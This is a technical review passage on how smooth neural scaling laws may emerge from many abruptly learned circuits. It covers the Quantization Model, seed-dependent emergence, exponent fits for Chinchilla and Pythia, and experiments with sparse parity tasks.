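These experiments count against the idea that a circuit appears from nothing within a few steps. Michaud and colleagues' assumption that a circuit is either learned or not can still describe the circuit's effect on the loss. Let $X_k$ be the share of the circuit's weight $w_k$ that the network has gained. $X_k$ is close to 0 on the plateau, even if the circuit's parts have grown tenfold, and close to 1 after the transition.

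The number of partly formed circuits at any time depends on how use frequencies are distributed. In the two-part example, the circuits that are between 10% and 90% formed at time $t$ are those with use frequencies between $1.75/t$ and $2.85/t$, or between 0.00175 and 0.00285 at $t = 1{,}000$. Circuits used more often are nearly complete, and those used less often have barely affected the loss. If use frequencies range over many orders of magnitude, with no large cluster in that band, only a small minority of circuits are partly formed at any time. If all the frequencies were within a factor of 1.5 of one another, there would be a time when every circuit was partly formed.

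When a circuit is learned depends partly on its random starting values. Suppose one seed gives a circuit a starting product of 0.001 and another gives it 0.00001. The difference has no visible effect on the loss at the start, but by $t = 2.3/p$ the circuit is 91% formed in the first run and 9% formed in the second. If training stopped there, a researcher would record the circuit as learned in one run and missing in the other. By $t = 5/p$, both runs would have learned it.

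In this example, the learning probability $q_k$ rises from near 0 to near 1 during training, even though every run would eventually learn the circuit. Real runs might instead settle permanently into different solutions. In either case, if the all-or-nothing picture describes learning well, repeated runs near the transition should fall into two groups, with few in between.

### Two groups of runs

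Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using far more seeds than most studies do. In one task, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and trained 200 networks at each size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one from networks that added the longer numbers well and one from networks that mostly failed.

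As the networks grew, the successful cluster became larger relative to the failing one, and the most common score jumped when the successful cluster became the larger of the two. The mean score rose more smoothly, as did the fraction of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right and the mean score among those runs. The one exception was that highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the number of layers went from two to three. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Above that minimum, network size mostly affected how likely a run was to succeed.

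A sum counted as correct only if every digit was right, which can create an artificial gap between good and bad networks. The researchers therefore also recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes continuously as the network improves, and the runs formed clusters on this measure too.

Larger networks are not always more likely to succeed. In another task, researchers trained networks to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per network size. As the networks got wider, their mean score first fell and then rose. The scores of the successful networks kept rising with width, but over a range of sizes fewer networks succeeded. A model of emergence that assumes $q_k$ always increases with size would be wrong about this task.

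Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models from scratch many times, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, they repeated this with 80 different random replacements for each mixture.

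| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | Scores of the 80 runs on the exam |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near 0% means that the model did not produce a valid answer. The groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned the answer format. The loss on the exam was also clustered, and a statistical test rejected a single peak ($p < 0.001$). The training loss of 80 runs, by contrast, had a single smooth and nearly symmetrical peak. A sum over circuits would produce this pattern if the answer format had only a small weight in the total.

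With 10% MMLU questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model relearned the format in every run. Size may explain this, but the researchers also trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for only two. All the runs also shared most of their starting parameters, so they may have differed less than runs trained from scratch would.

A third experiment produced two clusters for a different reason. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. Only the second rule is correct English. The researchers trained 80 networks per setting and tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers. With six layers and a training set that mostly favoured the correct rule, most networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The networks at 0% had also learned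 a circuit, but a different one that fitted the question examples equally well. Networks with three layers formed a single group at around 70% and followed neither rule consistently, which an all-or-nothing model would not predict.

These results support all-or-nothing learning of *abilities* more strongly than they support the sum over circuits. Being able to add 40-digit numbers does not reduce the loss on training sums of up to 35 digits, so training does not directly reward it. Training also does not directly reward using the correct grammatical rule on ambiguous questions. The circuits for these abilities may therefore have almost no weight in the training loss. The MMLU experiment is more relevant to the sum over circuits, because the training mixture contained exam questions and learning their format reduced the loss on them.

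### Random timing in ordinary language models

Repeating a sequence is useful for predicting ordinary text, so the ten-seed Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues examined provide evidence about circuits that do reduce training loss. The researchers used binary search over each run's 154 snapshots to find the point of emergence, which they defined as the first snapshot in which the model's most probable next token was correct. They also checked that models did not later go back to a wrong answer.

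On the number-repetition task, this point varied widely between seeds, and larger models reached it earlier on average. Most studies compare only finished models, so they count a run that would have learned the task a little later as a failure. A difference in learning speed can then look like a difference in what models of each size can learn.

The same overall pattern appeared in three further tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence. Even small models learned the first task early in training. In the third task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, John gives something away, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. At around 124 million parameters, models trained from most seeds still could not do this.

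In each task, the probability of the correct token stayed low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring snapshots, which were 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Measuring probability contributes to this shape. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token's score rises steadily relative to the others, its probability follows an S-shaped curve, while the loss on that token falls almost in a straight line until the probability is high. A sharp rise in probability is therefore weaker evidence of abrupt learning than a sharp fall in loss.

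Evidence from inside the models is more direct. The researchers took the last snapshot before an ability emerged and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next snapshot, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement. Several heads had to change together, such as one that attends to the previous token and one that finds what to copy. The rest of the model could evidently use these patterns before the heads produced them, which fits the account that a circuit starts working once its last missing part is learned. However, the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the test, so this result doesn't show how well the same replacement would work on other prompts.

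Emergence times also differed between prompts that tested the same ability. In the 410-million-parameter model, pairs of prompts for the repetition task shared about 23% of their most important heads, compared with 5% expected by chance, which suggests that they rely on partly shared mechanisms. The researchers speculate that some circuits carry out the repetition while others recognise when to apply it. If so, a single benchmark ability combines several indicators $X_k$, which can change at different times.

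One proposed reason why $q_k$ tends to rise with size is that each attention head may act as a separate search for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads has more chances to find it. In the synthetic parity task, adding heads consistently reduced the loss, but adding layers did not. Networks with eight or twelve layers failed to learn in 10,000 steps what a single layer learned reliably, so the number of parameters alone does not determine $q_k$.

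### How one run per size can create a jump

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. If runs either clearly succeed or clearly fail, performance in such a study can appear to jump suddenly with size even when the probability of success rises gradually.

Suppose there are five model sizes, and that the probability of learning some ability rises evenly from the smallest to the largest: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A model that has learned the ability scores 90% on a test, and one that has not scores 2%. Averaged over many runs, the scores at the five sizes would be about 11%, 28%, 46%, 64% and 81%, which is a straight line. A researcher with one run per size can never observe any of these averages. Every score is either 2% or 90%, with these possible outcomes:

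| Scores from the smallest to the largest model | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 8.5% |
| 2, 2, 90, 90, 90 | 19.8% |
| 2, 2, 2, 90, 90 | 19.8% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 90 | 8.5% |
| All five the same | 1.9% |
| At least one larger model scores worse than a smaller one | 41.4% |

The first four rows add up to 57%, so more than half of such studies would find a single clean jump. Two independent studies that each found one would place it between the same two sizes only 29% of the time.

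For their counting task, Zhao and colleagues connected the scores of networks of different sizes that were trained with the same seed number. One seed gave a sudden jump and another a nearly straight line. Sharing a seed number does not make these runs comparable, because networks of different sizes cannot start with the same parameters.

Researchers can distinguish a gradual rise in $q_k$ from a sudden one only by training several models at each size. With 200 runs, the standard deviation of the measured fraction of runs that learn the circuit is at most 0.035. Sometimes the rise is sudden, as between two and three layers in the addition task. GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition was measured with only one model at each size, so the data can't show which kind of rise occurred.

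## How circuit frequencies produce a power law

Averaging over many independent circuits keeps a run's loss close to the mean, but how the mean falls as networks grow depends on how the circuits' weights are distributed. If the weights fall off as a power of the circuits' rank, the mean loss follows a power law too. The argument takes a few lines of algebra, and its simplest version involves no neural network.

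### A learner that only memorises

For Hutter's learner, which makes errors only on features it has never met, the expected error after $D$ examples is

$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^D \approx \sum_k p_k\,e^{-Dp_k}$$

Each term falls exponentially, and the terms for common features become negligible long before those for rare ones. If all $m$ features are equally common, the whole error falls as $e^{-D/m}$, much faster than any scaling law. A slower decline requires features whose frequencies differ widely.

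Suppose that the feature of rank $k$ has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, where $a$ is a positive constant. Distributions of this kind are called Zipf distributions, after the linguist who found one in word counts. After $D$ examples, the learner has met most features with frequencies above $1/D$, which are those up to a rank of about $n \propto D^{1/(1+a)}$. The next $n$ features have frequencies not far below $1/D$, and the learner has missed many of them. Each contributes roughly $1/D$ to the error, so together they contribute about

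$$n \times \frac{1}{D} \;\propto\; D^{\frac{1}{1+a}-1} = D^{-\frac{a}{1+a}}$$

Including even rarer features changes the constant but not the exponent. The exponent is 0.5 for $a = 1$ and about 0.09 for $a = 0.1$. Hutter fitted power laws to the exact error curves and got values close to these.

Frequencies that fall exponentially with rank also produce a power law, but the error then falls as $1/D$. This exponent of 1 is several times larger than those measured for language models. In this model, these smaller exponents require a long tail of rare features.

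### The Quantization Model

Michaud and colleagues put circuits in the place of memorised features. Besides all-or-nothing learning, they assume that a network learns the most useful circuits first and that use frequencies follow a power law:

$$p_k = A\,k^{-(1+a)}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sum_{k} k^{-(1+a)}}$$

The constant $A$ makes the frequencies add up to 1, so that each prediction uses exactly one circuit. Suppose that every circuit lowers the loss by the same amount, $g$ nats, wherever it is useful. Its weight is then $w_k = g\,p_k$, and a network that has learned the first $n$ circuits has a reducible loss of

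$$R_n = g\sum_{k>n} A\,k^{-(1+a)} \approx gA\int_n^\infty x^{-(1+a)}\,dx = \frac{gA}{a}\,n^{-a}$$

The reducible loss is therefore a power law in the number of circuits learned. Further assumptions about what limits $n$ turn this into scaling laws:

- **Parameters.** If every circuit takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the number of parameters $N$, and $R \propto N^{-a}$.
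- **Data.** Suppose a network learns a circuit only if at least $\tau$ training examples use it. About $Dp_k$ of the $D$ examples use circuit $k$, so the last circuit learned satisfies $Dp_n = \tau$. This gives $n = (AD/\tau)^{1/(1+a)}$ and $R \propto D^{-a/(1+a)}$.
- **Training steps.** With plenty of fresh data, the length of training may be the limit instead. If learning a circuit takes a number of steps proportional to $1/p_k$, as it did for the two-part circuit, the exponent is again $a/(1+a)$. Dependence between circuits can change this result (see "Circuits that depend on one another").

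The data exponent is the same as in Hutter's model. It is smaller than the parameter exponent because each new circuit needs no more parameters than the last but is useful less often, so finding enough examples of it takes more data.

If $a = 0.34$, a value researchers have measured for the parameter exponent, the most common circuit helps with 28% of predictions and the thousandth most common helps with about one in 37,000. Doubling the number of circuits learned cuts the reducible loss by 21% ($2^{-0.34} = 0.79$) and requires about 2.5 times as much data ($2^{1.34}$).

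| Circuits learned | Reducible loss | Parameters needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (starting point) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times as many | 0.79 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 times as many | 0.46 | 10 | 22 |
| 100 times as many | 0.21 | 100 | 479 |

Halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times as many parameters and about 15 times as much data.

The gain $g$ can differ between circuits. Michaud and colleagues also consider a network that, before learning a circuit, assigns the token a probability equal to its overall frequency $p_k$. If learning the circuit multiplies that probability by a fixed factor, every circuit has the same gain in log-probability and the power law is unchanged. If learning the circuit instead raises the probability to 1, the gain is $-\log p_k$, which is larger for rare circuits. The reducible loss then contains an extra term proportional to $n^{-a}\log n$.

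This logarithm hardly bends the curve, but it lowers the measured exponent. With $a = 0.34$, the slope on logarithmic axes is about 0.25 after a thousand circuits and 0.28 after a million. A fitted exponent could therefore be well below $a$ even if the rest of the model were exactly right.

### Why the curve becomes smoother

Learning circuit $n$ removes a fraction $a/n$ of the reducible loss. For $a = 0.34$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is 0.034%, so the individual steps soon become too small to see.

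Chance variation between runs also shrinks, at a rate that follows from the variance formula. The number of training examples that use a given circuit varies between datasets, so it is uncertain whether a network will learn the circuits near rank $n$, which make up the frontier. Under a power law, the frontier covers a fixed ratio of ranks, say from $n/2$ to $5n$, so it contains $cn$ circuits for some constant $c$.

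Each frontier circuit has a weight of roughly $w_n$. If the circuits are independent, the standard deviation of the loss is therefore proportional to $w_n\sqrt{cn}$. The reducible loss itself is $n\,w_n/a$, so

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{reducible loss}} \;\propto\; \frac{w_n\sqrt{cn}}{n\,w_n/a} = \frac{a\sqrt{c}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A network with a hundred times as many circuits has relative fluctuations a tenth as large. Hutter obtained the same rate for the learner's running average error, whose relative fluctuation falls as $D^{-1/(2+2a)}$, or as $n^{-1/2}$, because $n$ grows as $D^{1/(1+a)}$. As with the ten thousand equal circuits, even a weak correlation shared across the frontier would eventually stop this decline.

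The threshold $\tau$ controls how wide the frontier is. In Hutter's model, one example is enough to learn a circuit. Michaud and colleagues assume a threshold much larger than 1 and say this makes their scaling curve less noisy than Hutter's. A high threshold leaves fewer circuits in doubt because larger counts vary less relative to their average. If a dataset contains 100 uses of a circuit on average, the actual number typically differs from 100 by about 10, but if it contains one use on average, the actual number is often zero or two.

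The table compares the two cases for $a = 0.34$, assuming that circuits appear in the data independently. In both cases, the circuit of rank 1,000 has an expected number of examples equal to the threshold.

| | Threshold of 1 example | Threshold of 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks with a learning probability between 10% and 90% | About 540 to 5,400 | About 910 to 1,110 |
| Standard deviation relative to reducible loss | 0.7% | 0.2% |

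The advantage holds when the two learners have reached the same rank. If they instead had the same amount of data, the learner with the higher threshold would learn only about 3% as many circuits as the other, and its relative fluctuations would be about 1.7 times larger.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) starts from Hutter's model and gives one reason a learner might need many examples. It studies artificial data built from several levels of hidden rules. The learner can infer a rule only once the correlations the rule produces stand out from sampling noise. For $L$ levels, with $v$ symbols and $m$ rules per symbol, the number of examples required grows as $v\,m^L$. The learning curve is S-shaped because performance is poor until the learner has about that many examples, after which it generalises.

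### A smooth past does not determine the tail

The formula for the loss can also be written in terms of the circuits that a network has learned:

$$L = L_0 - \sum_{\text{learned } k} w_k$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of a network with no circuits. Circuits that no network has yet learned do not appear in the sum, so every loss measured so far would be the same whether those circuits continued the power law, ran out, or were more numerous than it implies.

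Suppose $a = 0.34$ and the list of circuits stops at the millionth, with the rest of the text unpredictable. Until the model has learned the millionth circuit, its losses are identical to those for an endless list. After 100,000 circuits, 1.7% of the original reducible loss would remain if the list were endless, but only 0.9% if it were finite. A power law fitted at that stage would match the losses perfectly but put the floor too low, so a researcher using it would overestimate the remaining improvement by a factor of nearly two.

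Hutter encountered a finite list of features in real text. The features were the first 20,469 words of a book, and more than half of the words appeared only once. The learning curve roughly followed a power law at first, but later the error fell faster than the fitted line because the book had a finite number of different words to learn. The error floor was known to be zero here. For a language model, researchers must estimate the floor from the curve itself, so a finite list would appear as a curve that levels off sooner than forecast.

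The loss curve is smooth if many nearly independent circuits of similar weight lie on the frontier at each stage. Extrapolating the curve also requires the frequencies beyond the frontier to continue the same pattern. Past success at extrapolating scaling laws is some evidence that they do, but averaging over circuits provides no evidence of this.

### Circuits that a network never learns

The Quantization Model assumes that networks learn circuits strictly in order. A power law can survive a great many exceptions to this. Suppose a network never learns every $M$-th circuit but otherwise learns in order up to rank $r$. Its reducible loss, measured from the original floor, is

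$$R = g\sum_{j} p_{jM} + g\!\!\sum_{\substack{k>r \\ M\,\nmid\, k}}\! p_k \;\approx\; g\,M^{-(1+a)} + \left(1-\frac1M\right)\frac{gA}{a}\,r^{-a}$$

The first sum covers the circuits that the network will never learn. This sum is constant because $p_{jM} = M^{-(1+a)}p_j$ and the $p_j$ add up to 1. The second sum covers the circuits that the network has yet to learn. It is the original tail multiplied by a constant, so it still falls as $r^{-a}$. The number of circuits learned is $(1-1/M)\,r$, a fixed fraction of the rank, so the parameter and data exponents do not change either.

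For $M = 10$ and $a = 0.34$, the missed circuits, which the network never learns, account for 4.6% of the original reducible loss. When the network reaches rank 100,000, the circuits it will learn later account for only 1.5%. Most of the remaining reducible loss then comes from the missed circuits, but a researcher who estimates the loss floor by fitting the curve would mistake that loss for unpredictability in the text.

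Missing a random tenth of the circuits has nearly the same effect, and different runs can miss different ones, so we can't tell from the exponent which circuits a network has learned. The exponent does change if the missed share depends on rank. For example, if a network can learn only a share proportional to $k^{-b}$ of the circuits near rank $k$, the part of the loss still to be removed falls as $r^{-(a+b)}$.

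### Predicted and measured exponents

The derivations imply that if the parameter exponent is $a$, the data exponent must be $a/(1+a)$, which is always smaller. Researchers can measure both exponents.

In the work that produced Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the losses of several hundred models with

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{B}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{C}{D^{\beta}}$$

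Hoffmann and colleagues found $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For that $\alpha$, the Quantization Model predicts a data exponent $\beta$ of 0.25. Michaud and colleagues noted that the measured exponents were slightly closer to this prediction than to the equal exponents that some other theories imply.

That modest support disappeared when Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a figure in the original paper and refitted the same formula. They found exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With a parameter exponent of 0.35, the Quantization Model implies a data exponent of 0.26.

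| Models | Parameter exponent | Data exponent implied by the Quantization Model | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' models | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla study, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla study, refitted | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 (for training steps) |

The Pythia figures come from Michaud and colleagues, who left the largest of their seven models out of the parameter fit because it broke the trend. Their exponents for training steps are too low, while the data exponents in the other rows are too high. In two rows the data exponent exceeds the parameter exponent, which is impossible in the basic model whatever the value of $a$. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from many earlier studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict the model.

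Some of the mess comes from the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss without one, and a constant floor flattens the curve. If the reducible loss follows a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the total loss has a slope on logarithmic axes of

$$\alpha \times \frac{\text{reducible loss}}{\text{total loss}}$$

When the reducible loss is 22% of the total, an exponent of 0.34 in the reducible loss appears as 0.076 in the total loss. The two parameter exponents may therefore describe similar behaviour. If so, the circuits' frequencies would fall as about $k^{-1.34}$, and reading the exponent from the total loss would wrongly give $k^{-1.08}$.

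The floor is a less likely cause of the mismatch in the refitted Chinchilla data, since the formula includes one. An obvious possible cause is the assumption that every circuit takes up the same number of parameters. If circuit $k$ needs a number proportional to $k^c$, the parameter exponent becomes $a/(1+c)$. Setting $a = 0.59$ and $c = 0.68$ then reproduces both refitted exponents. But $c$ is an extra constant chosen to fit the data, so the two exponents no longer test the model.

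Another weakness is that the model treats parameters only as room for circuits. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, larger networks also learn more efficiently. The exponents can deviate from the model's predictions even when an experimenter sets the frequencies, as in the parity tasks in "Experiments on tasks whose parts are known".

### Parameters and data together

If parameters and data are both limited, the simplest assumption is that the scarcer one determines how many circuits a network learns:

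$$n = \min\left(n_N,\; n_D\right), \qquad n_N \propto N, \quad n_D \propto D^{1/(1+a)}$$

Parameters and data are both fully used when the two limits are equal, which requires $D$ to grow as $N^{1+a}$. For $a = 0.34$, each doubling of the parameters requires about 2.5 times as much data. Training computation is roughly proportional to $ND$, so at this balance the reducible loss falls as computation to the power $-a/(2+a)$, or about $-0.15$. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and data at similar rates, but in this calculation data should grow somewhat faster.

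The bottleneck also implies that extra data helps a large network more than a small one with no room for further circuits, whereas in Hoffmann and colleagues' additive formula, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two approaches where data are scarce. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for many passes over 100 to 400 million distinct tokens of web text. For each combination of model size and data, they tuned the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that limits memorisation.

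They tested a law based on the Quantization Model, which they credit to a 2026 article by Michaud. With $U$ for the number of distinct tokens, it is

$$L = L_\infty + \left(\frac{B}{N} + \frac{C}{U^{1/(1+a)}}\right)^{a}$$

The expression in brackets is proportional to $1/n$. It has the right limits when either parameters or data are unlimited, but Xu and colleagues point out that the derivations do not determine its form in between. They therefore proposed a more flexible version, called SoftQ:

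$$L = L_\infty + \left(B\,N^{-\rho} + C\,U^{-\rho/(1+a)}\right)^{a/\rho}$$

The constant $\rho$ sets how abrupt the transition between the two limits is. A value of 1 gives the first law, and very large values give nearly the strict minimum.

The comparison included a law from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023), in which repeated data and excess parameters have less and less value. The table shows each law's root-mean-square error in the loss. For the middle column of errors, Xu and colleagues fitted the laws to runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the loss of runs with 400 million. The last column uses runs from *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

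| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 runs | Predicted 400-million-token runs | Runs from the other study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Based on the Quantization Model | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The law based on the Quantization Model had about half the error of the additive law on the 20 runs and used one fewer constant. SoftQ had a still lower error of 0.008. This is about the same as the spread between seeds that *Pre-training under infinite compute* reported for a model of similar size, so a better formula could explain little more.

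The improvement comes mainly from the interaction between size and data. According to the fitted SoftQ law, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest. The fitted additive law gives 0.35 for both. Xu and colleagues observed directly in their runs that the gap between small and large models widens with more data.

These results are good evidence that parameters and data interact when data are scarce. They are weaker evidence for circuits, because a formula with a similar interaction could fit well for other reasons. The prediction test also extended the data by only a third, and the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters.

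The fitted constants are a bigger problem for an interpretation in terms of circuits. The value of $a$ should describe how often text calls on each circuit, and both sets of runs used text from the same collection, DCLM. Yet the constants differed greatly:

| | Xu and colleagues' runs | Runs from the other study |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, law based on the Quantization Model | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Floor, same law | 0.23 | 2.32 |
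| $a$, SoftQ | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Floor, SoftQ | 0.31 | 2.44 |

Over a narrow range of losses, a small exponent with a low floor produces nearly the same curve as a large exponent with a high floor, so the fits cannot reliably distinguish these combinations. When Xu and colleagues left out the 400-million-token runs, the fitted floor of both laws fell almost to zero. Taken literally, a floor of zero would mean that a large enough network with enough data could predict every token of web text with certainty. SoftQ still predicted the losses of the omitted runs to within 0.01 nats.

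## Experiments on tasks whose parts are known

An experimenter who designs an artificial task can choose its parts and how often each occurs, then check whether a network learns the parts one at a time and in the expected order. Most such experiments use parity tasks.

### Many parity tasks in one

In sparse parity, only some bits of a string affect the answer, and the network has to learn which ones. If only the first, fourth and seventh bits of 10110100 count, their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the number of ones is even and the answer is 0. Changing the fourth bit changes the answer to 1, while changing the second has no effect.

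The task suits experiments on all-or-nothing learning because finding only some of the positions does not help. A 100-bit string has 161,700 possible sets of three positions.

The learning curve for a single parity task can still be predictable on average. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) applies a general formula for scaling curves to networks that learn the parity of 4 bits out of 40. Neither loss nor error visibly improves for the first few hundred steps, but the formula extrapolates the curve accurately. Each point is a mean over more than 100 seeds, so this result does not predict when any one run will succeed.

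Michaud and colleagues combined many such tasks into one, which they call multitask sparse parity. Each input begins with control bits, exactly one of which is 1. That bit selects a subtask, and each subtask has its own set of positions in the remaining task bits. Here is an example with three subtasks:

| Control bits | Task bits | Positions that count | Values there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
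| 100 | 10110100 | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 10110100 | 2, 3, 8 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 10110100 | 3, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Every example belongs to one subtask. A network that has not learned the subtask can do no better than chance, which gives a loss of 1 bit per example, and a network that has learned it perfectly has a loss of zero. The weight $w_k$ is therefore $p_k$ bits, and the floor is zero. The experiment can test whether the network learns subtasks abruptly and in what order, but it cannot test additivity, because the mean loss is a sum over subtasks by construction.

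### Five hundred subtasks

Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, each depending on 3 of 100 task bits. They made the frequency of subtask $k$ proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, so $a = 0.4$. The most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples, and the rarest makes up about one in 17,400.

The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the researchers trained them with Adam on the cross-entropy loss. To study network size and training time, they trained for 200,000 steps, drawing 20,000 new examples for each step. An average batch contained about 6,900 examples of the most common subtask but only one of the rarest. To study dataset size, they trained a sufficiently wide network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and recorded its lowest test loss. More than half of randomly drawn sets of 10,000 would contain no example of the rarest subtask.

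The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. Networks learned more subtasks, roughly from the most to the least frequent, when they were larger, had more data or trained for longer. In each case, the mean loss approximately followed a power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) measures the smoothing in a related set of parity tasks, where the drop in the weighted total was 22.6 times as broad as the median drop for a single task.

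These experiments show that an ordinary network, trained in the usual way, can produce a smooth scaling curve out of many abrupt improvements. But the researchers supplied the separate subtasks, the power law, and control bits that indicate which subtask applies. Text has no such labels, and whether it divides into separate parts at all is an open question.

### Exponents that miss their predictions

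Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiments with other values of $a$. The curves still looked like power laws, but their exponents often differed from those derived in "How circuit frequencies produce a power law".

| What limits learning | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | $a$ | Below $a$ when $a$ is small, above it when $a$ is large |
| Training steps | $a/(1+a)$ | Consistently higher: about 0.45 instead of 0.29 for $a = 0.4$ |
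| Data | $a/(1+a)$ | Much higher when $a$ is small |

For training steps, part of the reason is that rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. The prediction assumes that learning time is proportional to $1/p_k$, but the measured time scaled more like $p_k^{-0.81}$. The rarest subtask is about 6,000 times less frequent than the most common one, but under this scaling it takes only about 1,150 times as long to learn. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap.

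Michaud and colleagues suspect that their stopping rule affected the data-scaling result. When a network trains repeatedly on the same examples, its test loss can reach a minimum and rise again while the network is still learning more subtasks. When the researchers counted those later subtasks too, the number learned grew roughly as $D^{1/(1+a)}$, as predicted. For parameter scaling, they suggest that a larger network may be easier to train, in addition to having room for more subtasks.

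As of January 2026, Michaud still regarded the mismatch between the predicted and measured exponents as unexplained. The mismatch limits what we can infer from exponents in language models, where neither the frequencies nor the parts are known. If networks miss the predicted exponents even on a task built to satisfy the theory, then a match or a miss on text is only weak evidence about whether the loss is a sum over circuits.

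### A model with the skills built in

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, argues that a toy model of emergence should predict a curve, including where the threshold lies and how wide the transition is. The Quantization Model assumes abrupt learning, so it cannot predict the width. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives the transitions from gradient descent.

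They first wrote each subtask, or skill, as a function $g_k$. On examples of subtask $k$, it equals 1 or −1 depending on the parity, and on all other examples it equals 0. The correct output is $S\sum_k g_k$, where $S$ is a constant that sets the scale of the answers. The model then receives the $N$ most frequent of these functions ready-made and has to learn only how strongly to use each one:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k\,y_k\,g_k$$

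Each skill has two adjustable parameters, $x_k$ and $y_k$, whose product $R_k$ is the skill's strength. Learning is complete when $R_k = S$. With squared error, the loss is

$$L = \frac12\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k\,(S - R_k)^2 + \frac{S^2}{2}\sum_{k>N} p_k$$

Only one $g_k$ is nonzero on any example, so no example of one skill affects the parameters of another. The skills are "decoupled", and each behaves like the two-part circuit in "How one circuit is learned". If $x_k$ and $y_k$ start equal, gradient flow gives

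$$\frac{R_k(t)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k S t}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the number of steps.

If the starting strengths are small enough, the model learns in stages, finishing one skill before the next begins. Suppose we count a skill as beginning at 5% of full strength and finishing at 95%, and that $a = 0.6$. For the first skill to finish before the second begins, the starting strength must be below about 1/350 of $S$. For the fourth to finish before the fifth begins, it must be below about 1/17,000,000 of $S$. For the hundredth to finish before the next begins, it must be below $10^{-160}$ of $S$, which is unrealistically small. Strict stages can therefore describe only the first few skills, after which the transitions overlap.

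The scaling law holds despite the overlap, because rank and time enter the formula only through the product $p_k t$. Longer training therefore moves the same pattern of learned, partly learned and unlearned skills towards higher ranks. Nam and colleagues derived power laws, including their constant prefactors, for four cases.

| What limits learning | Skills learned | Exponent | Value for $a = 0.6$ |
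|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a rank proportional to $t^{1/(1+a)}$ | $a/(1+a)$ | 0.375 |
| Data | Those that occur at least once | $a/(1+a)$ | 0.375 |
| Parameters | The first $N$ | $a$ | 0.6 |
| Compute, $N \times t$ | The first $N$, with $N^{1+a}$ proportional to $t$ | $a/(2+a)$ | 0.23 |

The exponents match those derived earlier from the Quantization Model. Here the function $g_k$ is already in place, so one example is enough to learn a skill, as it was for Hutter's memorising learner. The best use of a fixed amount of computation is again to balance the two limits, here by training just long enough to learn the $N$th skill.

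All four exponents are derived by assuming infinitely many skills. In a simulation with 50,000 skills and $a = 0.1$, Nam and colleagues found that the loss departed from the expected power law. Correcting for the finite number of skills improved the prediction.

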